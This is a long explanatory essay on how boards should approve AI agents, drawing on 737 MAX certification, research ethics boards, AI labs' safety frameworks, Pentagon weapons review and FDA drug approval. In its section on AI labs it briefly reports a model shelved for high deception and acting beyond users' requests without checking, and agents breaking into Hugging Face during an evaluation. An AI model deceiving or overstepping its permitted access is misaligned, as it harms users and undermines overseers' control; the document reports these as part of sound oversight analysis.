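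In the accidents, the pilots had to recognise the fault among many other warnings. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor also led to false speed and altitude readings and set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would respond to all of this together. The pilots also didn't know about MCAS, because Boeing had got the FAA's permission to leave it out of the flight manual.

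The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the fault on its previous flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

The assumption about pilots also influenced how much evidence Boeing had to produce. Because Boeing expected pilots to prevent the worst outcome, it rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic. Under the fail-safe principle, a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor. The lower rating justified using a single sensor, which left less protection if the pilots didn't react.

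Even the calculation for that lower class was questionable. A failure rated "hazardous" may occur no more than once in 10 million hours. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's safety assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the probability that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The review called this a non-standard approach. Multiplying in this way is especially doubtful for a false alarm, because a broken sensor can make an ordinary climb look like an approaching stall.

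#### What the delegated checkers didn't pass on

The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. It had originally kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing too in the last few months before certification.

Some of Boeing's representatives knew about problems that the FAA never heard about. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact", and a representative agreed. In December 2015, another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the next year raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues decided that no redesign was necessary, and the House Committee on Transportation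 and Infrastructure found that the engineer didn't tell the FAA.

Representatives could not easily take a question to the regulator. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle it internally first. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA also had trouble connecting the information it did receive. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the pilot had known about it.

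Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded design many times, and that agency staff had observed it in flight tests. An unfinished FAA review found gaps in the information but no breach of the rules. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report and blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The international reviewers were more restrained, but they also found that separate groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, so nobody at the FAA could easily see its significance.

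The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This seems likely for the single sensor, since a Boeing engineer had noticed the problem. It is less clear that the FAA would have questioned the four-second reaction time, which came from its own guidance. An independent checker can easily approve a bad assumption if everyone in the industry shares it.

### The reform law and Boeing's position in 2026

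In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, a major reform of aircraft certification (Aviacionaldia, 2025). Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with their work.

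The FAA also brought in experts independent of the project to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, which compares both sensors. The team included specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight test, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft from Boeing in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA's own final check had also failed to catch the missing bolts. An inspector who sees a finished aircraft can't easily check work hidden behind a wall panel.

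In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years. AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* notes that the delegation includes engineering approvals as well as inspections. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months of comparable results, the FAA (2026) announced on 17 July that Boeing could again issue certificates for all aircraft of both models.

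Alternating weeks are a good way to test delegated checking, because both groups inspect aircraft from the same production lines. If Boeing's inspectors had found far fewer faults than the FAA's, the agency would have had reason to suspect Boeing's inspectors of being too lenient. Comparable results are weaker evidence that they are strict enough, since both groups can miss the same faults and Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. The results also concern only whether factories build aircraft correctly, so they show very little about whether Boeing's representatives would now report a dangerous assumption in a new design.

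When it resumed partial delegation, the FAA (2025) said that its inspectors would use the time saved for more valuable checks. They would observe critical assembly stages, study trends and check whether employees could report problems without fear of retribution. This is probably a better use of a small staff than signing every certificate, especially for catching faults that can't be seen once the aircraft is complete.

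### How much credit certification deserves

The 737 MAX was an exception to a very good safety record. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. The review's chair credited certification with a "major role" in making aircraft this safe.

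It is hard to say how large that role was, because airlines also improved pilot training, maintenance and navigation over the same period, and investigators used accidents and near misses to work out what to change. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, many describing incidents that would otherwise have remained unknown. A joint FAA and industry programme used safety data to choose improvements to aircraft already in service, their equipment and their crews' training. The FAA says this work helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

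Certification can't account for all of that improvement, because airlines flew many of the same aircraft types throughout the decade. It probably explains much of the reliability of engines and flight controls, but less of the recent decline in accidents. Investigation and certification also depend on each other, because investigators find failures that the rules overlooked, and certification then makes manufacturers prevent those failures in every new design.

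Some dangers also lie outside the aircraft. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A perfectly designed airliner would still have been in the helicopter's path. Likewise, a board can approve an invoice agent that makes no mistakes of its own, and the company can still lose money because somebody in purchasing enters a false order.

### European rules for AI in aviation

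The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now adapting certification to AI. In a 2026 paper, EASA distinguishes four levels by how the system relates to its user. Level 0 covers information that doesn't support a decision. At level 1, the system assists a person, for example by recommending a route. At level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system can act under the person's direction or supervision. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the user may be in another place or not present at all during the operation.

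The evidence required depends on the system's level and the possible consequences of a failure. Under EASA's guidance for levels 1 and 2, developers describe the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on separate data. This "learning assurance" replaces some of the checks on conventional software, because engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to instructions a programmer wrote. Where people rely on the output, developers must also show that users get an explanation they can understand in time to act on it. At level 2, developers must examine how people and the system share tasks and recover from misunderstandings.

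The guidance for Level 3 is less settled. EASA has published a draft that extends the guidance to this level and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. If nobody is present to correct a mistake, the developer can't count a pilot's reaction as a safeguard. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" at the lower levels isn't enough, as the four-second assumption about the 737 MAX illustrates.

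In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed AI rules. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the rules cover assistance and teamwork between people and AI. They therefore do not extend to level 3. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and EASA says it responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

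### What a board for AI agents can copy

A board can rate each failure by the harm it could do if nobody stepped in to stop it. In the bank-details step, a wrong account number could send several large payments to a thief if the clerk did nothing, so the step needs strong evidence even if the applicant promises that a clerk will call every supplier. The board can then give the calls as much credit as the tests with planted forgeries justify, provided that the clerks were also handling their usual alerts during those tests.

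The board can also decide who checks what according to how severe a failure would be. The technical team could check its own tests of invoice reading, while people who work for the board test the payment lock. The board should write down in advance which checks it will keep, because it will be most tempted to delegate them when a launch date is near. Any employee who runs checks for the board should be able to contact it without asking a manager first.

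The board can repeat a random sample of the delegated tests. Suppose the technical team reports 1,000 results and a reviewer repeats 60 of them. If 5% of the team's results are wrong, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This takes far less work than repeating every test, and the team can't know which results the reviewer will choose. But it doesn't help if the team left out an important test, so the reviewer should also add a few tests of their own.

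The target of one failure in a billion hours is much harder to copy. Aircraft engineers can often measure how frequently parts fail and arrange them so that they fail independently. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a language model misjudges a letter, and two copies of the same model don't fail independently. The board should be suspicious of a dossier that gives such a low failure rate for an agent.

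The methods of DO-178C don't suit the model either. Tests could run every line of the agent's code without showing how it would respond to an unfamiliar request. But the payment cap, the lock on supplier records and the rule that holds the first payment to a changed account can be ordinary programs. These are short, and testers can check each condition separately, as they would for software at level A. So it makes sense to put the most important limits in ordinary programs and require the strictest evidence for those programs.

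Full certification would cost too much for most companies. Boeing could spread the cost of 91 certification plans over thousands of aircraft, but the invoice company has only one agent, whose model may change within months. A vendor that sells the same agent to 1,000 customers could afford much more testing and share the results with them. Each customer would still have to check its own permissions, supplier file and clerks.

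## Who sits on the board and who can overrule it

After people have checked the invoice agent's dossier, somebody has to decide whether the agent may start work. Suppose the company gives this decision to five employees who report to the finance director, and the director has already promised the savings to shareholders. The five could refuse, but they would risk their careers, and the director could approve the agent anyway. The company therefore has to settle in advance who sits on the board and what happens after it refuses.

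Research ethics boards have dealt with this problem for about half a century. In the United States, a hospital or university needs approval from one, called an institutional review board, for most medical experiments on people. These boards are the closest long-running model for a company's board because they judge individual proposals, often from their members' colleagues.

### Members, outsiders and pay

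*IRB membership* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) requires a research ethics board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. The FDA's parallel rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001) require at least one member whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no work or family tie to the institution. The members cannot all belong to one profession. One person can meet two of these requirements, so a shopkeeper could be both the only non-scientist and the only outsider on a board of five.

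The invoice company needs different skills. A purchasing manager knows how suppliers react to late payments, and a security engineer can judge whether the testers' attacks were any good. Someone trained in statistics will notice that 3,000 invoices from 30 suppliers aren't 3,000 independent cases. A lawyer can say what the contracts allow. None of these four has much reason to ask how a small supplier would survive a month without being paid, so the fifth seat might go to someone who has run a small business. That member also makes the specialists explain their reasoning, which can expose an assumption they all share.

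An outsider doesn't depend on the finance director for a promotion. But outsiders know less about the company and have to see confidential prices, and a single outsider is easy to outvote. Two outsiders who each spent a day a month on the board at €800 a day would cost €1,600 a month, much less than the €20,000 a month the company could expect to lose if nobody checked changes of bank details.

Whoever appoints and pays the members can usually replace them. Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the regulator, and many of them reported pressure. If accounts payable chose the board, it could drop members who refused approval too often. The company's directors could instead appoint members for a fixed term of perhaps three years and pay them the same fee whatever they decide. Long terms protect members who refuse approval, but also make it harder to replace anyone who doesn't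 read the dossier.

### Votes and vetoes

Suppose five board members judge proposals independently, and each votes against 70% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones. The share of flawed and sound proposals that the board refuses depends heavily on how many votes it takes to refuse one.

| Votes needed to refuse | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 41% |
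| Two | 3% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 16% | 1% |

If any member can block a proposal, the board will almost never approve a flawed one, but it will refuse two in five sound ones. Suppose the board sees 100 proposals, ten of them flawed. With a majority rule, it would approve one or two flawed proposals and refuse about one sound one. If two votes were enough to refuse, it would probably approve no flawed proposals but refuse seven sound ones. For payment agents, seven delays may well cost less than one extra fraud, especially if applicants can return with better evidence. For tools that sort email, the majority rule makes more sense.

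These figures are too favourable if the members don't judge independently. Five people who have read only the applicant's summary will tend to make the same mistake. It helps if each member reads the test results and writes down a provisional vote before the discussion, so that the first confident speaker doesn't sway everyone.

Equal votes also have a drawback when one member knows more about an issue than the rest. If only the security engineer understands that there is a gap in the payment lock, four other members can outvote the engineer. The board could give each specialist a veto within their own subject, provided the specialist states in writing what evidence would remove the objection. That requirement makes it harder to block a project out of mere dislike.

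### Overruling a refusal

Under American rules for research ethics boards, hospital officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has refused. Complaining to the hospital's management therefore won't get a refused study approved, even if the applicant is a head of department. The applicant can only answer the board's objections and ask it to reconsider.

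A company may have good reasons to let executives overrule its approval board. Executives answer for the whole business, while the board's members may lose nothing from a delay and so refuse too readily. Executives may also know something the board doesn't, such as that the present payment software will stop working in a month. But the executive who wants to overrule the board is often the one who wanted the agent in the first place. If the company allows overrides at all, it could reserve them for the directors and require written reasons. A finance director who wanted the agent would then have to persuade people who hadn't promised savings from it.

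Research ethics boards must also record their votes and their reasons for refusing a study or requiring changes, and must give the researcher the reasons for a refusal in writing. Written reasons help applicants and auditors, but they take time to prepare, and members who fear a lawsuit may write very little. Half a page is enough if it includes the decisive evidence and what would have changed the result.

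### How well research ethics boards decide

*Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes an undercover test of the system by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators invented a company, a doctor and a surgical product called Adhesiabloc, and sent three boards a plan for testing the product on people. They based the plan on a real product that was no longer on the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*.

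*Investigators win approval of fake medical product* recounts how three boards reviewed a plan for surgeons to pour a litre of Adhesiabloc, the fake product, into a woman's abdomen after an operation. Two boards rejected the plan, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, a commercial board called Coast IRB, approved it unanimously, and its minutes described the product as "probably very safe".

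Coast complained that GAO had deceived it with a forged medical licence and a false FDA clearance number, according to Medical Device Daily. Both could mislead an honest board, and the clearance number may have made the product seem safer than it was. But the other two boards saw the danger in the plan itself, and Coast's members, who had the same plan, should at least have asked why a litre of the product was safe.

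Investigators also invented an ethics board and named it in the fake company's application for an "assurance". Researchers must give this promise to follow ethical rules before they can receive federal money. GAO found that the US health department approved the assurance without any human interaction. The department was relying on the board to protect patients, but nobody had checked that it existed.

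One approval in three tries is too little data to estimate precisely how often boards fail, since it is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. It does show that an applicant who can choose among boards has an advantage. Under the majority rule above, a flawed proposal has a 16% chance of approval from one board, but a 41% chance of approval from at least one of three. A department in a large company could gain much the same advantage by resubmitting a proposal until the board's membership changed, so each dossier should list earlier refusals.

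Boards can also be too strict. Green, Lowery and colleagues sought approval for one low-risk study at 43 clinics for American veterans (*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, 2006). One clinic exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. About three quarters of the clinics sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Local conditions can justify some differences, but not a range from exemption to rejection.

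Later evidence doesn't settle whether the boards protect people. GAO found in 2023 that commercial boards' share of reviews of experimental drug studies had risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. It also found that federal agencies inspected relatively few boards, and recommended that the agencies work out how to measure the boards' effectiveness. Commercial boards can employ full-time specialists, and one board can review a study for many hospitals, which avoids the inconsistency Green and colleagues encountered. But commercial boards earn fees from applicants, who can take their next study to another board.

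### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI has published more detail than most AI companies about who decides whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

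The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group therefore acts as an adviser, much like the expert committees that vote on new drugs for the FDA. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group.

The framework makes it harder to overrule the group secretly. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also requires the company to write down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that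 justification. The company may not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This rule restrains executives only if someone else can challenge their judgement of what is acceptable.

OpenAI (2025) described its Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors, as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. When directors decide on safety, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the company's restructuring.

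The committee has used its power to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. Its requests for more data also delayed a model on many other occasions. This account comes from the committee's own chair, and the public doesn't know which models were involved or what the objections were. It is still better evidence of a working veto than a written rule alone.

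*Not For Private Gain* also describes the committee's weaknesses. Its members are all part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A member who wants to object must rely largely on information from the company's employees and may then have to defend the resulting delay at a meeting about the company's finances.

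#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to introduce in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

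This refusal had a real effect, since OpenAI gave up the planned launch of a flagship product. It came about two months after the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Another incident would have been very damaging, so executives had both commercial and ethical reasons to be cautious. The decision doesn't show what happens when the advisers want to stop a model that the chief executive wants to release.

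The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Deception isn't one of them, though the framework treats a low level of deception as possible evidence that a model is safe to deploy. A board that could refuse a model only when a score crossed a set threshold might have had to approve this one.

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It also dissolved its Preparedness team and divided the work among other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified an earlier Astra model as the company's first with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI had promised in the framework to provide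 an update before any model reached that level. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI was working out the necessary safeguards just as it needed them, which is when a board is under the most pressure to accept whatever is available.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a test in India

Executives also made the decisions at Anthropic under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether safeguards were sufficient, and informed the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The policy's third version weakened the company's commitment to pause, and the Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore it. A commitment to pause under stated conditions partly substitutes for an independent board, because executives who ignore it break a public promise, but they can avoid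 breaking that promise if they can rewrite the policy first.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of early 2025 left approval to internal councils, such as the company's AGI Safety Council. A council can include people from several departments, but if they all work for the company, the company can replace them.

A company can also bypass a board without overruling it. OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of the most capable models. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. The New York Times reported the claim in 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first disputed the claim but later acknowledged the test.

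Something similar happened before the attack on Hugging Face, although no release was involved. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the directors' committee. A board that rules only on releases may never see the most dangerous test, so the invoice company should require approval for live trials too. Its payment system should reject the agent's credentials until the board's secretary has entered an approval.

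### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons since 2012. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are semi-autonomous, and most of them don't need senior approval.

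The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two approvals under the January 2023 version. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the military fields it, the weapon needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. At each stage, any one of the three officials can therefore block the weapon. A working group from seven offices, including the department's lawyers and its chief tester, advises them.

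The early approval is sensible because it is much easier to refuse a project before anyone has spent years on it. The invoice company could also ask its board for a provisional opinion before it signs a contract with the vendor. But the Pentagon's procedure includes no outsiders, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need". Congress has since added some outside scrutiny by requiring the department to notify it of waivers and to report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

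Little is public about how the review works in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In August 2023, an official said that the process had started, but the department refused to comment on any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision was meant to let commanders and project managers go ahead, by making the procedure clear enough to follow.

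The absence of reviews could mean that the directive worked. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its makers have said that an operator makes the final decision to attack. If the prospect of a review encourages designers to keep a person in charge, it prevents some harm even if no weapon is refused. It could equally encourage them to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous when the operator has only a few seconds to object. Outsiders can't tell which is more common while the decisions remain secret.

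On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon must then review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's use of AI. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

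According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive's 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise by deciding when and where to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. US policy doesn't prohibit such weapons. The text doesn't require a human operator in the loop, though a defense official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive one "has always been in the loop".

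### Features that go with real refusals

Too few cases are public to measure what makes a board willing to refuse, but a correct mix of members isn't enough. The three boards in GAO's test worked under the same membership rules, yet two refused and one approved. Fees from applicants probably don't explain the difference either, since the two boards that refused were likely commercial too. Those two apparently understood what a litre of the product could do to a patient, so a company should probably care more about whether members can judge the main danger than about whether every department has a seat.

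Independence from executives seems to help. OpenAI's committee of directors obtained both of its formal delays, and the published rules give the chief executive no power to overrule it. But executives can also refuse, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, and a company's own staff can block a deployment, as Waymo's internal board shows. Independence probably matters most when a refusal is expensive and no recent accident has frightened management. Outsiders are least likely to hear about those cases.

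The clearest pattern is that some proposals never reach a board. Nobody overruled the joint board on the test in India, and no senior official approved or refused an autonomous weapon between 2012 and early 2019. Appointing excellent board members may give a company no protection if its departments can start an agent without asking the board.

Most of the known refusals at AI companies were delays, and the invoice company's board should expect the same. It might let the agent read and match invoices but not make payments until testers have spent three weeks trying, and failing, to get money sent to a new account. That decision would have a fair chance of surviving the finance director's objections, because two of the board's five members are outsiders, two votes are enough to refuse, and only the directors can overrule the board.

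## How much proof to require: the record of medicine

The five members of the invoice company's board could agree about every test result and still vote differently, because one wants to be 99% sure that the agent is safe and another would accept 70%. The board needs a way to decide how sure it must be before approving an agent. Drug regulators have faced this question since the 1930s, and researchers have tried to measure the harm from requiring too little proof and from requiring too much.

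### How a drug gets approved

In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. A research ethics board must also approve it.

Trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo. Each phase puts more people at risk, but only after earlier results have given some reason to continue.

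The company then applies for approval. The FDA has traditionally asked for at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Its staff aim to review the data within six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. For a difficult application, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, usually in public, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. The FDA then approves the drug for a stated use, or refuses and tells the company what is missing.

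Congress created this system in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937, an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. No law required the company to test the mixture first, and more than 100 people died. From 1938, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could go ahead if the agency didn't object in time.

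The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of babies, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008). Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. A 1962 law then required companies to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe. It also required the FDA's express approval, whereas before a drug could be sold if the FDA did not object. Requiring proof that a drug works makes sense because every drug has side effects, and one that doesn't work has no benefit to make up for them, though proof that thalidomide worked as a sedative would not have protected anyone.

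### Harmful drugs that the FDA approved

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999, is probably the best-known false approval of recent decades. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *News Briefs* also mentions the diabetes drug Rezulin, which damaged the liver, and the cholesterol drug Baycol, which damaged muscles. The two drugs left the market within about a year of each other.

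Withdrawals are fairly rare. In Canada, 22 of the 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%) later left the market, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. The FDA approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010, and only three had been withdrawn after a median follow-up of 11.7 years. But 32% of the 222 had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or a public safety notice, according to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017).

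The FDA's rate of false approvals in those years was therefore about one in 75 or one in three, depending on the definition. The lower figure is closer to what a board should count as a false approval, because the higher one includes drugs that were given new warnings. A new warning doesn't show that the FDA should have refused the drug, since it often lets doctors keep a useful drug away from the patients it would harm. But the lower figure leaves out ineffective drugs that remain on sale.

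Trials miss dangers partly because they are small and short. Most trials that support an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 333, by the 3/*n* rule. At that rate, 3,000 people in a million users would have the side effect.

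Vioxx caused heart attacks, a harm that is harder to notice because many older patients have them anyway. A doctor who sees one can't tell whether the drug caused it. The extra heart attacks show up only in a comparison with similar patients who didn't take the drug. The invoice company has the same difficulty with overpayments, since clerks make them too. If it kept sending a random sample of invoices to clerks after the agent was approved, it could compare the agent's overpayments with theirs.

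### The cost of waiting

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They called this the "drug lag", because patients in Europe often got new medicines first. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

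Patients seem to have gained a good deal from this. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access gained patients 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons lost them at most 56,000. They call the second figure an extreme upper bound, because they blamed every withdrawal on the new system and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. It could still be too low if their data understated how many people Vioxx harmed, but the harm would have to be more than three times that figure to cancel even the smallest estimate of the gain.

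The deadlines may also have done some damage. A study led by Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before a deadline as at other times. These drugs were four to five times as likely to be withdrawn or need serious warnings later, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The FDA said it found no significant difference in its own figures, but the researchers rechecked their work and stood by it. Drugs that missed the deadline had fewer problems, which wouldn't be explained by difficult applications taking longer and turning out worse.

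The argument continued for years. Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of drugs, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that it disappeared once they corrected errors in the data and allowed for other causes. The study of 222 drugs that Brennan described also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. So the effect is probably real, though perhaps smaller than first estimated.

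If so, how a board speeds up its decisions matters. Adding reviewers can shorten a review without making it less thorough, whereas a deadline can make reviewers stop before they have finished. A board that promises an answer within 30 days should be free to answer "not yet" and list the missing evidence. Otherwise, an applicant could benefit from submitting a confusing dossier.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

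*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examines 409 committee meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared, or 88%. By the end of November 2022, the agency had approved 97% of the new drugs the committees supported and 20 of the 60 they opposed.

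Not all of those 20 approvals were cases of the FDA overruling a committee. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved only eight of the 66 drugs with a negative vote. The drugs it eventually approved despite a negative vote waited a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days for drugs with a positive vote, so many companies had time to collect new evidence. Six times, a committee that had voted against a drug reversed itself in a second vote. But the FDA usually didn't ask for a second vote, so nobody knows whether the new evidence would have convinced the other committees.

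It is also hard to tell how much influence the advisers have. Daval and colleagues point out that committees may be good at predicting what the FDA already intends to do, or that the agency may arrange a committee to get the answer it wants.

The agency has also consulted its advisers less often, holding 50 of these meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025, it went against its advisers in three of seven cases, compared with 16% of cases from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven cases are too few to show a change, since at a rate of 16%, three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9% of the time.

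The decline in meetings is much clearer. The FDA held 38 advisory meetings across all its products in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (2026). George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said of votes on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed" (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, September 2025). Daval and Kesselheim, two of the researchers who counted the votes, argue that the law requires regular meetings, according to RAPS. At least one committee voted on individual treatments again in 2026 (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*, 2026).

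An official who expects advisers to say no can choose not to ask them, and so avoid the embarrassment of overruling them. A company that relies on advisers should therefore decide in advance which proposals must go to them.

#### Aduhelm

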